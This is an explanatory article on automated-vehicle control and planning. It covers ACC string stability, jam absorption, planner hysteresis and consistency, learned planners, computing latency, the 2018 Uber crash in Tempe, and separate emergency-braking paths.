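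Wu and colleagues (2018) found that 6% automated cars, evenly spaced, would be enough to remove the waves. They assumed identical human drivers who react without delay. In *Leveraging vehicle connectivity and autonomy to stabilize flow in mixed traffic conditions*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) dropped both assumptions and found that one automated car could calm fewer drivers.

Theory predicts the direction of that result, but its size means little. The paper's formula gives drivers a delay of only about 0.01 seconds, far shorter than any human reaction time, and the comparison introduces delay and differences between drivers at the same time. The best controller Li and colleagues found also gives no weight to the gap. It holds close to a preset speed, which suits oscillations around a known speed but not everyday driving. If traffic ahead slowed permanently, the car would slow by only part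 of the difference and eventually hit the car ahead.

### Slowing down to absorb a jam

In jam-absorption driving, a single car removes a jam that already exists. The car slows well before it reaches the jam, so no new vehicles join the back while others keep leaving the front. Once the jam has disappeared, the car speeds up again. The car needs warning of the jam from some distance away, but it doesn't have to be automated, and a police patrol car could do the job.

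The absorbing car can cause a second jam behind it. *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (2025) simulates 2,000 cars in one lane, initially travelling at 22 metres per second. The simulated drivers damp small disturbances at speeds above 20.1 metres per second and amplify them at lower speeds. When the absorbing car slows to 15.5 metres per second, it forces the cars behind it into the unstable range, and the disturbance from its braking grows into a new wave that brings cars to a standstill.

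The study's remedy is for support cars further back to lengthen their time gaps. The second wave did not form with five support cars, one for every 200 vehicles, but with only one support car, the disturbance grew again behind it. The support cars could not remove the original jam alone, so the method needs both kinds of driving.

Only five of the 2,000 cars in the simulation were support cars, but each raised its time-gap setting from one second to 50 seconds. At 15.5 metres per second, that is a target gap of almost 800 metres. On a road with more than one lane, other drivers would move into that gap. The simulation had no lane changes, no delays and identical human drivers, so it is best read as a demonstration of the principle.

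Even there, the support cars saved 109 kilograms of fuel and reduced a measure of collision risk, but added 49.3 hours to the total travel time compared with no intervention, or about 90 seconds per vehicle. When the support cars returned to their normal gaps after the jam had gone, they recovered 27.1 of those hours, but the extra acceleration used 113 kilograms of fuel, which cancelled the saving.

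New waves also formed in a field trial on the A12 motorway in the Netherlands, which used variable speed limits to dissolve jams. According to *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles*, they appeared in 7 to 33% of the system's activations, mainly because more traffic was arriving. Slowing drivers with signs creates the same dense, less stable traffic as slowing them behind a car.

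### What carmakers and regulators ask for

Carmakers mostly tune ACC for the people inside the car. Openpilot's code shows how much weight comfort can have, although its developer, Comma.ai, is not a carmaker. One version of openpilot's planner chooses the accelerations that give the lowest total penalty over the next ten seconds. The total includes penalties for gap error, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but has no term for the cars behind. At 20 metres per second, the published weights penalise 1 m/s² of acceleration at any step of the plan as much as a gap about 44 metres too long or 24 metres too short.

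Short gaps discourage other drivers from cutting in. A carmaker that offered only long gaps might reduce stop-and-go waves but still lose customers, because they would notice the cars cutting in ahead of them but not the waves they had prevented.

Carmakers have had little legal reason to choose differently. In 2021, Ciuffo and colleagues attributed the lack of legal requirements for ACC to the driver's duty to supervise it. They called for rules that guarantee string stability in ACC and any more automated system.

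The main international standard for ACC is ISO 15622. The summary of its draft fourth edition, *Intelligent transport systems*, lists a basic control strategy, minimum functions, the driver interface, responses to faults and performance tests. It does not mention string stability, though the full text may require it. Carmakers don't have to follow an ISO standard unless a law or contract makes it binding.

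Ciuffo and colleagues found no string-stability test in UN Regulation 157, the UN's 2020 lane-keeping rules. Their finding does not cover later amendments or the newer UN rules on automated driving. A useful string-stability test would have to include slow oscillations, the shortest gap setting and a slope.

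## Keeping a planner's decisions steady without making it slow

Better controller gains do not help a car whose planner keeps reversing its decisions. The car still starts and stops because the controller accurately follows each new plan.

Many planners generate a set of possible paths and speeds, give each one a score that combines risk, discomfort and lost time, and choose the one with the lowest score. If the planner starts afresh in every cycle, it doesn't take its previous choice into account. When two plans have almost the same score, small estimation errors can then make the planner switch between them from one cycle to the next.

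### How noise reverses a close decision

Suppose a car is approaching a junction, and its planner picks the action with the lower penalty. The true penalties are 5.0 for going and 5.1 for yielding, but the planner has to estimate them from uncertain measurements of the cross traffic. Its estimate of the difference has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, yielding will appear to have the lower penalty in 31% of cycles. A planner that runs ten times a second, with an independent error each time, will reverse its decision about four times a second.

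In practice, errors tend to last several cycles because tracking software smooths its estimates. The planner therefore reverses its decisions less often, but each reversal lasts longer, which gives the brakes and engine time to respond.

The simplest form of hysteresis is a switching margin, where the planner keeps its current plan unless another plan's penalty is lower by more than a set amount. The table shows results for several margins at the same junction. The last column shows how much the margin delays the car's switch to yielding if a new hazard raises the penalty for going by 0.5 per second, ignoring noise.

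| Switching margin | Reversals per minute from noise | Added delay in a needed switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | none |
| 0.2 | 66 | 0.4 s |
| 0.4 | 7 | 0.8 s |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 s |

A margin of 0.1, equal to the difference in cost, would be far too small, because the margin has to be large compared with the noise. At 10 metres per second, a margin of 0.6 makes the car travel 12 metres further before it switches. The margin can also keep the car on the slightly worse plan for a while, but this matters little when the costs are so close.

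Another option is to switch only after the new plan has had a lower estimated cost for several cycles in a row. If five cycles are required, noise alone would trigger a switch in only about 0.3% of five-cycle stretches. But this rule delays every switch by about half a second, even an urgent one. A margin still allows an immediate response to a large, sudden change. If a child steps into the road and the cost of going jumps by 100, the car can switch in the next cycle with any margin in the table.

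### Penalties on jerk and on changing the plan

Planners also discourage abrupt movement by penalizing jerk, commonly by summing its square over the whole plan. Going from no braking to 3 m/s² of braking in half a second then incurs three times the penalty of doing it over 1.5 seconds. This makes each reversal gentler but prevents few of them, because the planner can still switch between two smooth plans with nearly equal scores.

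A consistency penalty acts on the decision itself. The planner compares each candidate with its previous plan and adds a penalty that grows with how much they differ. It acts as a switching margin, so a small adjustment needs only a slight advantage to be chosen, while a change from going to yielding needs a large one. The penalty can be dangerous in an emergency, which may require the largest change.

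One solution is to rule out plans that risk a collision. The planner in *On-Road Trajectory Planning for General Autonomous Driving with Enhanced Tunability*, by Gu, Dolan and Lee, gives an infinite penalty to any plan that comes too close to an object, so no gain in comfort can make up for it. The other penalties still have to be balanced against each other. If the penalty on swerving is too low, the car swerves abruptly around an obstacle, and if it is too high, the car never returns to the middle of its lane after passing one. Gu and colleagues warn that tuning the weights on these penalties by hand quickly becomes unmanageable as their number grows, and that weights chosen for one situation often fail in another.

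The shape of a penalty matters as well as its weight. Gu and colleagues' penalty for sideways movement rises exponentially with the size of each step. Two sideways steps of two units each incur a total penalty of about 15, while a step of one unit and a step of three incur about 23, so the planner spreads a swerve evenly. For speed, they limit acceleration and jerk instead of penalising them, because an engineer can choose a limit in physical units.

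An infinite cost can also make decisions unsteady. If the minimum distance is 50 centimetres and the estimate wavers between 49 and 51, the planner will forbid a plan in one cycle and allow it in the next. A hard safety limit therefore needs some hysteresis too, and the safe way to add it is to require a little extra room before the planner may return to a plan it has rejected.

### Continuing the previous plan

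Even with perfect measurements, a planner can depart from its earlier plan because of how its task is set up. Suppose a car is 3 metres to one side of its target and has three seconds to get there, so it moves sideways at 1 metre per second. After one second, 2 metres and two seconds remain, so the best speed is still 1 metre per second. But if the planner resets the deadline to three seconds each time it replans, it now chooses 0.67 metres per second. If it replans once a second, the car will still be 0.9 metres from its target at the original deadline.

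Werling, Kammel and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios*, keep successive plans consistent by using Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal for the rest of the journey. A planner whose objective function fits this principle will choose the remainder of its old plan again, as long as nothing else has changed. For example, it can add a fixed penalty for each second a manoeuvre takes instead of setting a new deadline in every cycle. The time already spent then adds the same penalty to every remaining option, so it cannot affect the choice.

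The guarantee covers only what Werling and colleagues call non-reactive manoeuvres. If another car moves unexpectedly, or the estimate of its speed fluctuates, the planning problem changes and so may the solution. Cost functions of this kind remove the reversals that the planner itself causes, but the car still needs a margin against noise.

The starting point of each plan also determines whether the controller or the planner corrects the car's position. Werling and colleagues keep planning separate from the controller's feedback loop. Suppose a gust pushes the car 20 centimetres to the left. If the next plan starts from where the car should be, the controller corrects the 20-centimetre error in its fast loop. If the plan starts from the measured position, the controller has no error to correct, so the planner has to make the correction. The planner's longer latency is then part of the feedback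 loop, and noise in the measured speed passes into every new plan.

Starting from the planned position causes problems when the car cannot keep up. A heavily loaded car on a hill may fall several metres behind its plan, and the planner would then judge gaps from a point ahead of the real car. A designer can restart the plan from the measured position once the difference passes a limit, though this causes a jump in the plan. Gu and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their planner first works out a reference path and speed from the map and the traffic, then plans a short local trajectory from the car's measured state back to that reference.

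### Commitment, branching plans and legible movement

A planner can also keep to a decision until a specific event occurs. In *Safe and Efficient Coexistence of Autonomous Vehicles with Human-Driven Traffic* (2025), a car that cannot reach a traffic light during its green phase slows down under a standby plan. It keeps recalculating the period in which it could cross, and leaves standby only once that period overlaps with a green light. Because this change depends on a physical condition, the car does not have to compare two plans with nearly equal scores in every cycle.

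Commitment is riskier when the other party is a person, who may do something that no release condition covers. A car that has committed to going at a junction can refuse to go back to yielding over a slight change in how the planner scores its options, but it must still be able to brake for someone who has moved into its path.

When two plans look almost equally good, it may be better to delay the choice. A branching plan allows this because it has a single first stage, followed by a separate continuation for each way the situation might develop. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 40 metres from a give-way line. Stopping comfortably at 2 m/s² takes 25 metres, so the car can hold its speed for another 15 metres, or 1.5 seconds, whether it will eventually go or yield. A planner running at ten cycles a second collects 15 estimates in that time. If their errors are independent,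 averaging them cuts the chance of choosing the worse plan in the earlier junction example from 31% to about 3%.

Latency uses up some of this time. If the brakes respond half a second after the decision, only one second is left for collecting estimates. The shared first stage also has to be safe for every branch, so it may be slower than a plan only for going.

Delaying the decision also delays when other people can see what the car intends to do. Legible movement makes that intention clear early. If a car that means to yield brakes at once at 1.25 m/s², it slows from 10 m/s to about 8 m/s in 1.5 seconds, while an undecided car would still be travelling at 10 m/s. A driver on the other road can use that difference in speed to tell that the car is yielding.

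A planner should usually keep plans open for more than one outcome while the evidence is poor, then signal clearly as soon as it has decided. Google's early cars signaled that they were about to go by inching forward at four-way stops, and the Austin encounter happened because the car did not follow through on that signal.

To test whether any of these measures works, engineers need to separate reversals from ordinary updates. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, a tool that looks for a likely cause of each large change of plan. Apollo, Baidu's driving platform, makes this easier by recording a reason for each new plan and the vehicle responsible. EVITA discards routine changes, such as small adjustments in a turn, and keeps those that another road user caused.

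### Planning for the other driver's response

An ordinary planner predicts what other road users will do and plans around that. An interaction-aware planner also models how they will respond to the car. This helps when the car has to merge into dense traffic, where a gap may open only after the car starts moving towards it.

*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) treats the encounter as a game between two drivers. Each driver's plan is scored on safety, comfort and travel time, and each driver's choice limits which plans are safe for the other. The planner looks for a pair of plans in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own, known as a Nash equilibrium. To find one, it adds up how much each driver could gain by changing plans and searches for a pair that brings the total close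 to zero.

The search takes less than 50 milliseconds. Naidja and colleagues tested the system at a junction without signals on a test track, using an automated Renault Zoé and a car with a human driver. They report comfortable, humanlike trajectories. This is evidence that the calculation can run fast enough in a real car, but a track test with one other driver provides little evidence of how the system copes with the range of people on public roads.

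A game at a junction usually has two equilibria, one in which the automated car goes first and one in which the other driver does. The table gives illustrative costs for the automated car, and the other driver's costs mirror them.

| | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | 10 (both brake hard) | 0 |
| Car yields | 2 | 4 (both wait) |

With these costs, going is the better choice when the probability that the other driver will yield is above two-thirds. Suppose both sides put it at 80%. Going then has an expected cost of 2 and yielding 3.6, so both go. Each sees the other moving and lowers the probability to 30%. Going now has an expected cost of 7 and yielding 2.6, so both stop. Each then sees a stationary car and raises the probability again, and the cycle repeats.

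Both sides in this example predict and optimise sensibly, but they fail because each predicts that the other will give way. A more accurate model of the other driver may not help if that driver uses a similar model of the car. Something has to distinguish the two sides, such as a rule about who arrived first or a clear early movement by one of them.

An interaction-aware planner, which models how other road users will respond, still has a decision threshold, so a fluctuating estimate can reverse its choice. Naidja and colleagues' solver also searches partly at random, so it could in principle settle on a different equilibrium from one cycle to the next. Interaction-aware planners therefore need a switching margin as much as simpler ones do.

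Some newer planners combine prediction and planning in one calculation. *Predictive Planner for Autonomous Driving with Consistency Models* (2025) describes a planner that produces the car's plan and its predictions of other road users together instead of alternating between them. This avoids a mismatch in which the prediction assumes one plan and the planner chooses another, though human drivers may still not follow the joint prediction.

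### Plan consistency in learned planners

Many recent planners are neural networks trained on recordings of human driving. These networks may have no explicit cost function to which a designer could add a margin. Some also build each plan from random numbers, so the same scene can produce different plans unless the designer fixes those numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to connect one plan with the next.

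*CodeWAM* (2026) uses the previous plan as a reference when it scores new candidates. In an example with a new plan every half second, its planned speeds stayed compatible over three updates, while two other planners changed theirs by more than the accepted limit. In examples from *ExecDiffuser* (2026), successive plans keep heading for the open side of an obstruction instead of alternating between sides. *Echo Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a network to reconstruct the present scene from its own planned future and penalises any mismatch. This steadies the plans without adding computing time on the road, because the reconstruction is done only during training.

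Reusing an old plan can be dangerous when the situation has changed. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Not All History Helps*, point out that a stored plan's assumptions about speed may be wrong once the car brakes, stops, sets off again or starts following another vehicle. In one of their examples, an earlier planner kept relying on an outdated plan. Its path looked reasonable for three seconds, then drifted and overlapped with another vehicle at six seconds.

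The StableDrive planner learns how much weight to give the previous plan in each situation. On a standard set of recordings, its successive plans were 0.85 metres apart on average, compared with 1.23 metres for the best earlier result. Using one previous cycle worked better than using two or four.

The researchers also picked out 189 moments when cars were stopping, restarting or changing speed. In these cases, StableDrive's plans were only 7% more consistent than the earlier planner's, but they led to a collision about half as often (1.5% against 3.1%). Dropping an old plan at the right time seems to have mattered more for safety than keeping plans consistent.

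Steadiness and safety do not necessarily go together in a planner. Liu, Song and colleagues list ten planners that all scored between 97 and 99 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions but ranged from 59 to 91 on a comfort measure that compares consecutive plans.

Almost all of this evidence comes from recordings, in which the next scene is the same whatever the planner chooses. A planner that alternates between going and yielding would score poorly on consistency without making the car start and stop. Only a closed-loop test can show whether steadier plans lead to steadier driving.

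### The time it takes to make a better plan

A planner can also avoid reversals by making better decisions, but the extra computing takes time. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) checks its own plans for likely collisions and revises those that fail. At the best setting, this improved closed-loop safety and raised the average time per plan from 0.36 to 0.43 seconds. When the planner treated every plan as suspect, the time rose to as much as 1.16 seconds.

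Planners that reason in words are slower still. *FactorDrive* (2026) averages 3.46 seconds per decision on a powerful data-centre processor. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose AI models drove a real Toyota Corolla by sending it commands. The fastest, OpenAI's Astra, took a median of 4.9 seconds to issue a movement command, and the car had typically travelled about 4 metres since the camera image the command was based on. Anthropic's Fable took 22 seconds and drove in a stop-and-go pattern, which made steering harder because the Corolla's steering took twice as long to respond from rest as when the car was rolling.

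Fable's repeated stopping and starting comes from slow decisions alone, without reversal or excessive gain. The models in the experiment were not designed to control a car in real time, so we can infer little about robotaxis from it.

One approach is to run slow and fast calculations in parallel. In *SWIFT*, a large network updates its representation of the scene once a second, and each update takes about 0.94 seconds. A smaller network makes a new plan ten times a second from the latest finished update and the current camera images. The large network is trained to predict the next two seconds, so its output is still useful when the small network reads it. In tests on recordings, the planner's score hardly changed when that output was 1.5 seconds old, as long as the small network also had current images. Without current images, the score fell from 90.9 to 87.8 out of 100.

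Another approach adjusts the amount of computing to the time available. *SlackDrive* (2026) scored 83.3 with a time limit of 180 milliseconds and 87.8 with a limit of 340. The longer limit produced better plans, but a car on a motorway travels almost 5 metres further in the extra 160 milliseconds, so the scores alone do not show which limit is safer.

Irregular timing can do as much harm as a long average delay. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) compared the UniAD planner running at a fixed rate with the same planner running in real time, where some frames took much longer than others. At the same number of frames per second, the real-time version drove clearly worse in closed-loop simulation. If a designer tunes a controller or predictor for one delay, the actual delay will be different on the slow frames.

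Computing time also understates the interval between plans. In road tests for *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a planner's calculation alone met a 1.2-second deadline, but the total time, including the steps before and after, did not. The planner received a new image every half second and could start only on one that arrived after its last calculation had ended, so 99.5% of plans came 1.5 seconds apart.

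Fast closed-loop planning is already practical for some learned planners. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) ran one inside the full Autoware system in simulation. The planner analysed the scene once and reused the result while refining each plan, which cut its computing time from 119 to 37 milliseconds in one configuration. The simulated car completed an urban route without a collision, producing about ten plans a second over more than 600 planning cycles.

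*ConsistencyPlanner* (2026) illustrates why a planner's speed matters. In a simulated right turn, three other planners responded late and hit an oncoming car that was turning left, while ConsistencyPlanner avoided it. The "consistency" in its name refers to its fast method of generating plans, and the paper's examples do not measure whether successive plans agree.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how dangerous it can be to steady a planner's decisions in the wrong place. On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo XC90 Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) crash report, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at 44 mph.

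The software never classed her as a pedestrian. It classed her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact, it alternated several times between "vehicle" and "unknown". It then classed her as a bicycle, as unknown, and as a bicycle again.

She moved steadily across the road, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not tell that she was crossing, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Neither prediction put her in the car's path.

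With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. Three-tenths of a second later, it predicted that she would be in the car's lane, and the steering plan was no longer possible. The software treated this as an emergency because avoiding her now required harder braking than the system allowed.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding in such a case. During this "action suppression", the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. Other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind 25 times in the previous 18 months, which made this concern plausible, although the NTSB does not say how many of those cars had braked unnecessarily.

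When that second ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from impact. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because it was not programmed to brake hard just to reduce a crash's severity. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator had been watching a television programme on a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

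Besides the pause, Uber's system capped braking at 7 m/s² and jerk at 5 m/s³. The jerk limit, which makes ordinary driving comfortable, added more to the impact speed than the pause did. At that jerk, full braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up, but only 1.2 seconds remained when the emergency began. By a rough calculation, removing the pause but keeping the jerk limit would have lowered the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have brought it below 20 mph.

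The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to an early NTSB report quoted by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the car had no emergency braking under computer control to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". According to the final report, Volvo's braking was also switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

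Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. It would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Uber had put the delay at the last stage, where every tenth of a second mattered, and had not fixed the unstable classification upstream. Keeping the woman's earlier positions when her class changed would have steadied the prediction without delaying braking. Uber made this change after the crash, and also gradually shortened the delay before removing it. The company reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. This suggests the delay had little benefit by then, although Uber had also improved the rest of the software, and the NTSB gives no figures for false alarms before or after.

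### False alarms and a separate path for emergency braking

Phantom braking is the opposite of the error in Tempe. Any rule that requires more evidence before braking makes phantom braking rarer but missed hazards more likely.

How much it helps to wait for a second report before braking depends on the kind of false alarm. If a sensor scans ten times a second and one scan in 10,000 reports an obstacle that is not there, a car that brakes on every report will brake falsely 3.6 times an hour. If the car waits for two reports in a row and the errors are independent, it will brake falsely about once in 2,800 hours, and it will react to real obstacles only a tenth of a second later. But a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one scan will probably look like one in the next. Waiting does little to prevent such errors, which may have caused many of the Tesla complaints. Better perception, or a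 second type of sensor that shadows do not affect, would help more.

A long wait before braking is very dangerous when the hazard is real. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres, so it can avoid an obstacle 30 metres away if it brakes immediately. If it waits one second first, it hits the obstacle at 15.5 m/s, or about 35 mph.

The car can brake partially while it checks the hazard. Braking at 3 m/s² during that second lowers the impact speed to about 10 m/s. If the alarm proves false, the car has lost 3 m/s of speed, which the driver behind can handle far more easily than a full emergency stop.

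Most of the methods that steady a planner would delay an emergency stop. A jerk penalty slows the build-up of braking, a consistency penalty favours the old plan, and a commitment may hold the car to it. Loosening them all to allow for emergencies would bring back the hesitation they were meant to prevent. Designers can avoid this by giving emergency braking its own path from the sensors to the brakes, with a simple test of whether a collision is close and no penalties for discomfort or for changing the plan.

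A separate path also covers cases in which the planner finds no safe trajectory. Gu and colleagues note that this sometimes happens with their planner, and that the car then needs an emergency planner, which they leave to other work. Learned planners have a similar need because nobody can predict everything a network will do. In *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021), a neural network drove test cars while a small rule-based layer guaranteed certain behaviours, such as stopping a minimum distance before a red light.

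The two paths must not interfere with each other, as they would have in Uber's car. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The brakes also need a fixed rule for which command takes priority, normally the one for stronger braking.

The emergency path needs its own strict test, since an oversensitive trigger would cause the kind of braking that led to the Cruise and Zoox recalls. One reasonable test is whether ordinary braking or steering could still avoid the collision. If so, the planner keeps control and has time to reach a steady decision; otherwise, the car should brake hard at once.
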